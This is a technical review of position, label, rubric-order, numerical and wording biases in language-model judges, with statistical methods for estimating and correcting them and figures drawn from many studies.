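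Harder material usually produced more flips. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. For GPT-4o-mini it rose from 12.7% to 38%. The flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths, probably because these two models can tell which JudgeBench answer is right, which makes the perceived gap between the answers large.

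Lech Mazur's benchmark deliberately keeps the quality gap small by having judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story, once in each order. @LechMazur (2026) reported in April that the median model flipped in 45% of the pairs where it gave a decisive verdict both times, and GPT-5.4 in 66%. A judge that chose at random would flip half the time, so a rate of 45% could come from indecision as much as from position bias. Random choice cannot push the rate above 50%, so GPT-5.4 must have reacted to the order. On average, the models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale when it came first. Mistral Large 3 strongly favored the second story.

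The judges could also decline to choose, which complicates the ranking. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave decisive verdicts on only 55% of the pairs. @LechMazur considers ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the cleanest judges because they combined few flips with good coverage. But DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest position bias among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, so position bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the same judge's bias on another.

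### Estimating the slot effect

Many rankings of language models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952. It gives every item i a score s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed wins most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually fix the sum of the scores at zero. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an effect for the order of items within a pair. In the notation used here, the log-odds that i beats j are s_i − s_j + b when i comes first and s_i − s_j − b when it comes second. This is the slot model with one b for all pairs and a score for each item instead of a separate gap for each pair.

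*DIAL* fits this model with a separate b for every judge. Its first theorem gives conditions for recovering b from the data. Showing one pair in both orders is enough, provided that comparisons connect all the items, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, each pair once. The three log-odds are s_A − s_B + b, s_B − s_C + b and s_C − s_A + b. The scores cancel in their sum, leaving 3b. In general, b is recoverable if the comparisons contain a closed loop around which the order effects do not cancel.

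A common leaderboard design fails this test because it compares every new model with the same reference model and always puts the reference first. The comparisons then form no loop, so b can't be separated from the reference's score. The data would look the same if the reference were 1 point better and the slot effect 1 point smaller. More data of the same kind won't help, but swapping the order of a single pair resolves the ambiguity in principle, and swapping more pairs makes the estimate precise.

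The theorem also matters for data preparation, because fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to averaged probabilities distorts the scores. Suppose A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1, and b is 2. Averaging over both orders shrinks each of these leads to 0.45 and the lead of A over C from 2 to 1.05. The two shorter leads now add up to 0.90 instead of 1.05, so no set of scores reproduces all three. The mismatch is small when b is small.

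*DIAL* used more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, each tested with the answers in both orders. One test used five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM4-9B, and kept nearly all pairs in a single order, swapping only 5%. A ranking that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices on three benchmarks, and adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made it worse still. Fits that included an effect for answer position stayed stable in both conditions, so a few swapped pairs can make a badly unbalanced data set usable.

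*BayesJudge* updates its estimate of the slot effect after each new pair of verdicts and allows ties. It gives A, a tie and B the weights e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ), where θ is the preference on that item and τ is how readily the item ends in a tie. A judge's position parameter β is added to θ in one order and subtracted from it in the other. The log-odds of A against B are then 2θ + 2β in the first order and 2θ − 2β in the second, so they don't depend on τ, and b in this report's notation equals 2β. The program keeps a large set of candidate values for β and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest pair of verdicts well. On artificial data with one unbiased and one biased judge, it estimated β at 0.01 and 1.40, consistent with the design. With only one order per item, the estimate for the biased judge remained far from the true value.

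Three judges compared summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. All three ran at temperature 0.

| Judge | Estimated β | Slot effect b = 2β | Chose first place both times | Chose second place both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 |

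The estimates can be checked against the counts, because b should be close to half the logarithm of the ratio between the two kinds of flip. That gives −0.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −1.16 for GPT-4o-mini, near the fitted values. It gives −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but one kind of flip occurred only once, so the ratio is too unstable to be a useful check. At b = −4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time when it did not call a tie. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero.

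*BayesJudge* suggests that combining different judges cancels their opposing effects. But these three judges all favor whichever answer comes second, so a panel of them would too. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is also hard to reconcile with that of Norman and colleagues, who found a position bias of only 0.041 for the model on chat answers. The summaries may have been closer in quality than the chat answers, and the prompts differed, but neither study isolates the cause.

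### Choosing a design

An evaluator can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, show each pair once in a random order, or show it once and subtract a fitted position effect.

| Design | Verdict on one pair | Average over many pairs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Slot effect cancels, often leaving a tie | Slot effect cancels | First place helps both answers equally |
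| One random order | Slot effect remains in full | Slot effect cancels on average | First place helps both answers equally |
| One order with a fitted effect | Corrected by the estimate | Corrected by the estimate | The same b holds for every pair |

For one particular verdict, such as the choice between two drafts or a single training signal, a random order offers no protection. For the win rate of one system against another it works well, and it covers twice as many pairs for the same money. Let M be the share of wins for A, averaged over the two orders, and f the flip rate. If there are no ties, the variance of the estimated win rate after n queries is

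M(1 − M)/n with one random order per pair, and

(2M(1 − M) − f/2)/n with both orders on half as many pairs.

Showing both orders is more precise only if the flip rate f exceeds 2M(1 − M), which is one half for evenly matched systems. With 1,000 queries and an even match, showing one random order per question gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Showing both orders gives 2.0 points at a flip rate of 17%, the median on JudgeBench, and 1.3 points at 66%, GPT-5.4's rate on the edited stories. For most judges, it is therefore better to use the extra queries on new questions than on second orders. This assumes that the evaluator has more questions to ask. If the benchmark is fixed and the budget covers it twice, showing both orders removes all the random error that comes from picking one order per question.

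Randomizing the order by coin toss also leaves some imbalance. On 80 questions, system A could easily come first 46 times and second 34 times. Assigning each order to exactly half of the questions avoids this and requires no extra judgments.

Fitting a slot effect makes the best use of sparse or lopsided data, but it requires the strongest assumption, that the effect is the same for every pair and task. GPT-4's flips in both directions on MT-Bench violate this assumption, as do the judges that favored one slot on MT-Bench and the other on DevBench. Fitting a separate b for each task would fix the second problem. To fix the first, the evaluator has to show the judge both orders of each pair, which allows the slot effect to differ from pair to pair.

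### More than two answers

A list of p answers has p! orders, but p rotations are enough to balance the positions, and Shi and colleagues used these. For three answers the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each answer appears once in each position, as in a Latin square. Suppose the weight of an answer depends on its quality plus a bonus for its position. Each answer then gets each bonus once, so averaging the logarithms of the choice probabilities over the rotations recovers the quality differences exactly, as it does for pairs.

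Rotations do not balance which answer precedes which. In the three above, A comes directly before B twice, and B never comes directly before A. If a strong answer makes the next one look worse, the rotations put B at a disadvantage when A is strong, and the evaluator needs all six orders to remove it. The evaluator can instead split the list into pairs, but judging every pair in both orders takes p(p − 1) queries for p answers. For ten answers, that is 90 queries, compared with 10 for rotations.

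In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, four judges also picked the best of three answers, and all had lower position consistency than on pairs. Consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, from 0.62 to 0.55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These raw figures exaggerate the difficulty of lists, because a judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in both orders of a pair half the time, but in all three rotations of a triple only one time in nine. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect consistency is 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.64 on pairs and 0.63 on triples, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly declines, from 0.40 to 0.26. This comparison is still rough because the triples came from just nine models.

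Multiple-choice tests raise the same problem. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, objects to the usual practice of shuffling the options once and comparing the scores. An answer may change after one shuffle because of the new position, the content of the question or sampling. Tamba's software runs every order of the options for each question and tests whether the choices cluster in particular positions, with confidence intervals. Shuffling usually also changes each option's letter, so a further permutation is needed to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter.

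### What agreement between the orders leaves open

If a judge flips its verdict when the answers are swapped, and one answer really is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The error rate over both orders is therefore at least half the flip rate, and calculating this bound doesn't require an answer key. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on JudgeBench was 38%, so at least 19% of its verdicts there were wrong.

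A judge that picks the same answer in both orders hasn't shown that the answer is better. The gap it perceives also includes the effects of length, tone and false citations, which stay with each answer when the order changes. Swapping also doesn't fully cancel position bias when one answer gains more from being first than the other does.

Norman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much error remains after swapping. Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with the JudgeBench labels on about 34% of items and flipped on 25%. Flips can explain at most 13 of those 34 points. The other 21 points would have to come from pairs where it chose the wrong answer in both orders. These pairs would be more than a quarter of those on which it was consistent. The split is approximate because the two rates come from separate runs, but it fits Shaik and colleagues' finding that stable verdicts were often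 wrong.

*DIAL* treats the corrected scores only as the judges' preferences, and uses a separate set of human comparisons to adjust them toward human preferences. With all 21 judges, a small number of human labels was enough to produce a ranking of models close to that of held-out human voters. With fewer model judgments, the ranking improved only if the human labels could also change what the judges had in common.

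## Permuting labels, rubric levels and criteria

When an evaluator swaps the order of two answers, the labels usually stay in place, so whichever answer comes first is "Answer A". The swap therefore changes both an answer's position and its label. A judge that seems to favor the first position may favor the letter A instead, and the evaluator can only tell which by varying position and label separately.

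Let d again be the quality gap between answers X and Y as the judge perceives it. Let p be the advantage of coming first and t the advantage of carrying the label A, so the slot effect b of an ordinary swap is p + t. Four prompts cover every combination of order and label. The table gives the log-odds that the judge picks X, with values for d = 0.5, p = 0.4 and t = 1.

| | X has label A | X has label B |
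|---|---|---|
| X comes first | d + p + t = 1.9 | d + p − t = −0.1 |
| X comes second | d − p + t = 1.1 | d − p − t = −0.9 |

The mean of the four cells is 0.5, which is d. Coming first instead of second adds 0.8 on average, or 2p, and carrying A instead of B adds 2, or 2t. An ordinary swap uses only the top left and bottom right cells. Their mean is also 0.5, so the swap cancels both effects, but it cannot show how much each contributed to the bias. Some evaluators keep the same label on each answer, so that X is "Answer A" in both orders. They use the left column, whose mean is 1.5 because the effect of place cancels but the full effect of the label remains.

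Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran this design on GPT-4. They showed the model a reference set, such as five countries, and asked which of two other sets was closer to or farther from the reference. They drew the sets at random, so neither should be chosen more than half the time. Some prompts labeled the two sets B and C, and others labeled them % and \*. The shares below follow from the totals they report.

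| Labels | First option chosen, usual labels (B or % first) | First option chosen, labels exchanged (C or \* first) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 78% | 29% |
| Symbols | 78% | 69% |

With the usual labels, a preference for a label looks the same as a preference for a position. After the exchange, GPT-4 mostly chose the option labeled B, which was now second, but with neutral symbols it mostly still chose the first option. Replacing the letters with symbols therefore weakened the label preference and strengthened the preference for first place. A majority vote over all 32 versions of the prompt chose each set half the time. Random sets and a fully balanced design nearly guarantee this result, and Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin toss would also produce it.

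### Symbol or place?

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; not the MT-Bench team) makes the best-known argument that labels matter more than position. The researchers tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct option was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. To find the cause, they measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the labels of the correct option. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 when they shuffled the labels across places, and 1.0 when they removed the labels. They concluded that most of the bias comes from the labels themselves. The evidence is imperfect because a model without labels does a different task, writing out an option or scoring its full text. In two Llama 2 models,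 removing the labels slightly increased the bias on two of the three exams.

Newer models give different results. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four answer options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31% to 48%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". But each set of labels ran in its normal order, so an aversion to the first symbol in each set would produce the same figures, and only shuffling the labels can rule that out.

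Ovcharov also separates the effect of content from that of position by moving the correct option through all four positions. A model whose choices don't depend on content still picks one option each time, so its accuracies at the four positions must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers some positions. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last. Its four accuracies added up to 143%, so content also affected its choices. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, and its accuracies added up to 201%.

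An evaluator can correct the bias without knowing whether the label or the position causes it. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D, which was also the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. The developers moved the option texts between the labels in three arrangements and took a majority vote, which corrects for either cause. Accuracy on their development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed. Three arrangements are also too few to put each of the four options in every position.

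### Estimating the preference once

Running every question in several orders is expensive. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed measuring a model's preference on a few questions and correcting the rest. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two parts:

P(label i) ∝ prior(i) × content(option at label i).

The prior is the model's preference for a label regardless of the content. It includes any preference for the label's position, because the label and its position move together. The method has four steps.

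1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run each with its options rotated through all the labels.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has visited every label once, so content adds the same amount to each average, and the remaining differences come from the prior.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities, and average them over the sampled questions.
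4. Run each remaining question once, divide the label probabilities by the prior, and rescale them to add up to 1.

Suppose a judge gives label A a probability of 0.9 when X carries it and 0.6 when Y does. The averages in step 2 correspond to √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73 for A and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a prior of 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B. Dividing by this prior gives X a probability of 0.71 in both orders, which is also the result of averaging the log-odds.

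Step 4 reduces the number of queries, and *SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives an example of it. The prior for four labels is 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the probabilities for a new question are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing these by the prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the answer changes from A to B. If 5% of the questions are rotated, a four-option test takes an average of 1.15 queries per question instead of 4. No step requires the correct answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that a prior from one subject area also worked in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were very different.

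PriDe's weak point is its assumption that one prior fits every question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separately measures how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered and how much those changes favor some labels over others. PriDe's improvement came mainly from making the remaining changes more even across labels. The totals for each label can therefore look balanced while many individual answers still depend on the order.

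PriDe also needs label probabilities, which commercial providers rarely expose, according to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 Turbo by sampling 100 answers, which uses up much of PriDe's savings. Even when available, the probabilities can be a poor guide to what the model would have written. In one test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the four answer letters together held only 12 to 14% of the probability, because the models were more likely to begin a sentence than answer with a letter.

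Among later methods, CalibraEval learns a general mapping from observed to corrected probabilities, while *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains the model to give consistent answers across orders.

### The order of rubric levels

A judge that scores a single answer has no second answer to swap, but its instructions often contain a rubric describing what each score means. Choosing a score from this list is a multiple-choice question. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. On one benchmark, this changed GPT-4o's score for 24% of the answers and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B for 46%.

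Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured the direction of the effect in six open models. They used ten orders of a five-level rubric: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of its reverse. Each level appears twice in each position, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last levels listed when grading the SummEval summaries. It also shows how much averaging over the ten orders raised the correlation with human scores, compared with ten readings in the usual order. HANNA is a collection of stories with human ratings.

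| Judge | Chose first place | Chose last place | Gain, HANNA | Gain, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.075 | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.021\* | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | −0.009\* | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.076 | +0.011\* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | −0.004\* | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.070 | +0.027 |

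\* The 95% interval includes zero.

All the judges read the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues conclude that permuting the levels improves agreement with humans mainly when the judge is strongly biased. The two judges with the most lopsided choices, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, gain on both datasets. But strong bias doesn't guarantee a gain. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest preference for particular positions across all four datasets, and it gained nothing on HANNA.

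Part of the gain may come from finer-grained scores rather than less bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten readings in one order are almost identical and give a whole number, while ten different orders give an average such as 3.6. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation on HANNA also rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although its bias stayed the same.

A few orders give most of the gain from ten. Three recovered 70% of it and five recovered 87%, while ten readings in the usual order recovered only 8%. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set, with no clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Li, Dou and colleagues found that random orders usually lowered the accuracy of judges other than GPT-4o, and so advise against them. But their judges scored each answer in only one random order, so nothing averaged out the effect of that order.

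Small changes in scores can also change which answer wins. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four candidates for each prompt, averaging scores over ten orders gave a different best candidate than the usual order on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect broken ties, since several candidates often get the same whole-number score.

Relabeling the levels is riskier than reordering them, because letters can carry their own meaning. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, reports that the same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 3.17 on a scale from E to A, where A meant the most sexist. An A is normally a good grade, so the two scales may not have been equivalent.

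### The order of criteria

Many prompts ask for several scores at once, for example for coherence, fluency and relevance. The order of these criteria is a separate source of bias, and reordering the rubric levels does not remove it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues rotated the criteria and found that position affected the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80. Averaging scores over the orders clearly improved agreement with humans in 6 of 12 cases. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29.

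An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking about each criterion in its own prompt. For the six criteria of HANNA, that takes 6 queries instead of the 12 in the balanced design. Separate prompts may also change what the score means. One of Padolsey's judges gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored clarity alone, but 4 out of 5 when it scored clarity along with other criteria.

### Rotations and full permutations

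Full permutation of n options takes n! queries, while rotations take only n. For five options, that is 120 queries against 5, and for a nine-level rubric, 362,880 against 9. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation full permutation needs by storing the model's processing of the question and reusing it for each order, but the number of orders still grows as n!.

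As with lists of answers, rotation puts each level in every position equally often but doesn't balance which level directly follows which. In the five rotations of a five-level rubric (12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234), level 1 comes directly before level 2 four times, and the reverse never happens. Five levels can form 20 ordered pairs of neighbors, and the designs differ greatly in how they cover them.

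| Design for five levels | Queries | Times each level fills each place | Neighbor pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 5 | 1 | 5 of 20, four times each |
| Rotations, forward and reverse | 10 | 2 | 10 of 20, four times each |
| Neighbor-balanced | 10 | 2 | 20 of 20, twice each |
| All orders | 120 | 24 | 20 of 20, 24 times each |

The neighbor-balanced design starts from 12534. Adding 1 to every number, with 5 becoming 1, gives 23145, and repeating this gives 34251, 45312 and 51423. Reading all five backward gives the other five orders. These ten orders put every pair of levels side by side equally often, while the forward and reverse rotations, which also take ten queries, never put levels 1 and 3 side by side. However, the levels no longer run in their natural sequence. Which levels are side by side probably matters little in rubrics, since random orders did as well as rotations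 in Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues' tests.

### Telling the judge to be unbiased

Instructing the judge to ignore order or labels takes almost no compute compared with extra queries, but it rarely works. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. The unevenness between labels on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. When Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomized the order and labels, it still chose the first option 64% of the time. The same statement made Llama 3.1 favor the second option. With rubrics, an instruction to ignore the order left 99% of the bias.

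Padolsey found that an instruction can make the bias worse. In data pooled from several models, a prompt to "avoid any position biases" raised the share of choices for the second option by more than 5 percentage points when the labels were (A) and (B), but the effect was different with other labels. The essay gives no margins of error, so the exact size is uncertain, but the direction fits the result for Llama 3.1. This may be because the instruction doesn't specify which way a model is biased, so the model may correct in the wrong direction or too far.

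Some other changes to the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice lowered the share of times it chose the first option from 68% to 58%. Giving rubric judges a worked reference point at each end of the scale cut the effect of position by about a third.

### Preferences for certain numbers

Reordering the levels of a rubric does not remove a judge's bias toward a particular label. The number 4 keeps its description wherever it appears, so a judge biased toward answering "4" will favor it in every order. This case falls in the left column of the two-by-two table, where each label moves with its content.

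Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, trace much of the habit of overusing certain scores to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On a scale from 0 to 9, the trained models gave most translations a score near 8, even for language pairs where human scores were spread differently. The raw models had no such peak, but they were usually worse judges. Changing the range of the scale worked best of the remedies the researchers tried, though they had no rule for choosing the range.

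Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the preference directly. They ask the judge for a random number within the scoring range and record the probability of each number, P(y). An unbiased judge would give all the numbers the same probability, U. The correction adds

λ · (ln U − ln P(y))

to the judge's raw score for each number y before converting these scores into probabilities. If a judge picks 4 with probability 0.4 on a five-point scale, U is 0.2, and with λ = 1 the correction halves the weight of 4 relative to a number with no bias. The researchers choose λ using a sample of answers with human scores, so unlike PriDe the method needs some labeled data.

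The experiments covered five small open models. Putting the grading instructions before the request for a random number usually worked better, because a model's preference for particular numbers depends on the task. This version raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summary coherence and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. About four fifths of the second gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47.

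The method barely raised the correlation for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, from 0.130 to 0.138. Most of the judges gave too many answers a 3, while the most common human score was 4. But they rarely produced a 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely.

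## Rewording the instructions and the text judged

The wording of a prompt can also affect the verdict, and permuting labels and rubric levels leaves most of it unchanged. In one prompt from *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge sees a conversation and the question "Is the response understandable?" In another, the question is whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Most people would treat these as the same yes-or-no question, so a paraphrase ensemble could include both.

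Rewording the judge's instructions doesn't change the text being judged, so the main risk is that the judge answers a slightly different question. Rewording the text may make it better or worse. Many reward models take no grading instructions, so only the user's request and the answer can be reworded.

### Building a paraphrase ensemble

The evaluator usually asks a language model for several rewordings, checks that they all require the same judgment, runs every case under every wording, and combines the outputs with a rule fixed in advance. The check is the hardest part. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use a program to verify that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers, give those answers the same meaning, use vocabulary that belongs to the task, and are not near duplicates. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark, in which one instruction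 reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a judge whose verdict stayed the same appeared inconsistent.

A program can catch a reversed scale, but it can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard. Language models also miss differences in meaning. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, one of the researchers checked 240 rewordings that a language model had approved and found that 78 changed the task.

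### Five wordings of each prompt

Researchers at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, ran the *Prompt Lottery* experiment on 12 datasets with six families of judging prompts, which covered dialogue quality, correct answers, summaries and other tasks. Not every prompt family suits every dataset, so they used 33 combinations of the two. They ran each combination with five models and five wordings, the original prompt and four alternatives written by Claude 3 Opus, for a total of 825 conditions.

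Human reviewers checked that the alternatives kept the intended meaning. Three language models then rated the wordings 79 to 84% similar, but two of them, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, also served as judges in the experiment. A program that compares the meaning of sentences gave an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although the overlap in vocabulary was only 0.38. Three annotators rated whether pairs of prompts asked for the same task, and their average of 76 out of 100 is high but leaves room for real differences between some of the wordings.

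The main statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several sets of ratings after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Ratings compared | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Models, same wording five times, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
| Human annotators, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
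| Models, five wordings, temperature near 0 | 0.40 |
| Models, same wording five times, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |

The 0.40 is an average across tasks. Agreement ranges from 0.26 on the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 on whether an answer follows from the evidence provided. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 0.24. Both averages are far below 0.89, so rewording changes many more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt at the same temperature. But sampling one wording at a temperature of 0.7 gives about the same agreement as using five wordings at a temperature near 0. Randomness may therefore matter as much as wording for an evaluator who already samples at such a temperature.

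The human figure comes from 10 annotators who rated 650 items. The models' lower figure is striking because each model is compared only with itself, while the human figure includes disagreements between people. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers rescaled the human statistics to run from 0 to 1 and don't describe doing this for the models. Human agreement is also lower on two other statistics, at 0.71 (average pairwise Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of ratings at a time) and 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha).

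### Rankings and human scores

A wording that makes the judge equally strict with every system changes many scores without changing any rankings. To see whether rankings changed too, the Upwork researchers ranked four models under the five wordings, using 100 answers per task. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third and Qwen 3.6 Plus from first to last. Models changed rank in 40% of comparisons for summaries, 10% for each of the other two tasks, and none for everyday dialogues.

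These results are the opposite of the pattern in the agreement figures, where judges were more consistent about correctness (kappa 0.47) than about the general quality of a response (kappa 0.28). Small gaps between the ranked models probably explain the difference. If several models answer nearly all the questions correctly, a few changed scores are enough to reorder them.

No wording was clearly the best. On the three datasets with human scores, the original wording ranked third or fourth of five in its correlation with those scores, but it was at most 0.02 below the best. Wordings with more similar meanings did not produce more similar verdicts. Combining all five made a larger difference, as these Pearson correlations with human scores show.

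| Dataset | Original wording | Average | Majority | Plurality | Plurality, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The paper reverses the usual meanings of two of these terms. It uses "majority" for the most common score and "plurality" for a score that more than half of the wordings agree on. Plurality discards every case without such agreement, which leaves only 59% of cases on tasks with more than two possible scores. The cases that are left are probably easier to judge, which would raise the correlation by itself. The last column shows the results when every case is kept and the average is used where there is no consensus. This method beats the plain average on only one of the three datasets, so an evaluator who has to score everything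 has little reason to prefer plurality.

Averaging the five wordings improves on the original wording by 0.05 to 0.12. The researchers didn't compare five wordings with five sampled answers to one wording, so some of this gain may come from judging each case five times.

They also trained a classifier to predict when the first verdict will match the consensus, so that the evaluator can skip the other wordings. They estimate this cuts calls from 5 to 1.99 per case. But they apply the classifier's 69% skip rate to all cases, when it holds only for stable ones. On tasks with more than two scores, where the first verdict matches the consensus 44% of the time, the classifier's published error rates imply about three calls per case.

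### Separating wording from noise

Suppose two judges each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses at random under every wording. The second always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the rest. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) use this example to show that an evaluator cannot tell sensitivity to wording from randomness by the average verdict alone. The evaluator has to test different wordings and run each one more than once.

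*JudgeSense* does this by running each item twice under each of two wordings. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σpₖ², and one run of each wording agrees with probability Σpₖqₖ. The change in agreement due to rewording is then

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

This can't be positive, so rewording can lower expected agreement but not raise it. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the loss for 25 judges on 880 items, nearly always at temperature 0, and treated a loss of less than 2 percentage points as too small to matter.

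| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Better of two answers | A or B | 4.5 points | No |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points | No |

Models from one developer often behave alike and so don't count as independent evidence, which the last column allows for. Claude Haiku, which was typical on coherence, gave the same score to 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was identical, but to only 79.2% when the wording changed. The average loss on coherence falls to 7.4 points when scores of 4 and 5 count as one verdict and lower scores as another, so more than half of it comes from the width of the scale. Most of the changed scores moved by a single point.

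Noise can hide the effect of wording. If a judge always says yes under one wording and always says no under another, rewording lowers agreement by 100 points. If noise makes the judge say yes 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second, rewording lowers agreement by only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

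Feng and colleagues found the same effect by changing the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B. They measured variation between wordings and between repeated calls on the same scale. As they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, variation between calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. An ordinary measure of spread across wordings was about 0.055 at both temperatures, because most of the spread at temperature 1 was noise. Lowering the temperature to make a judge more repeatable can therefore make it more dependent on a particular wording.

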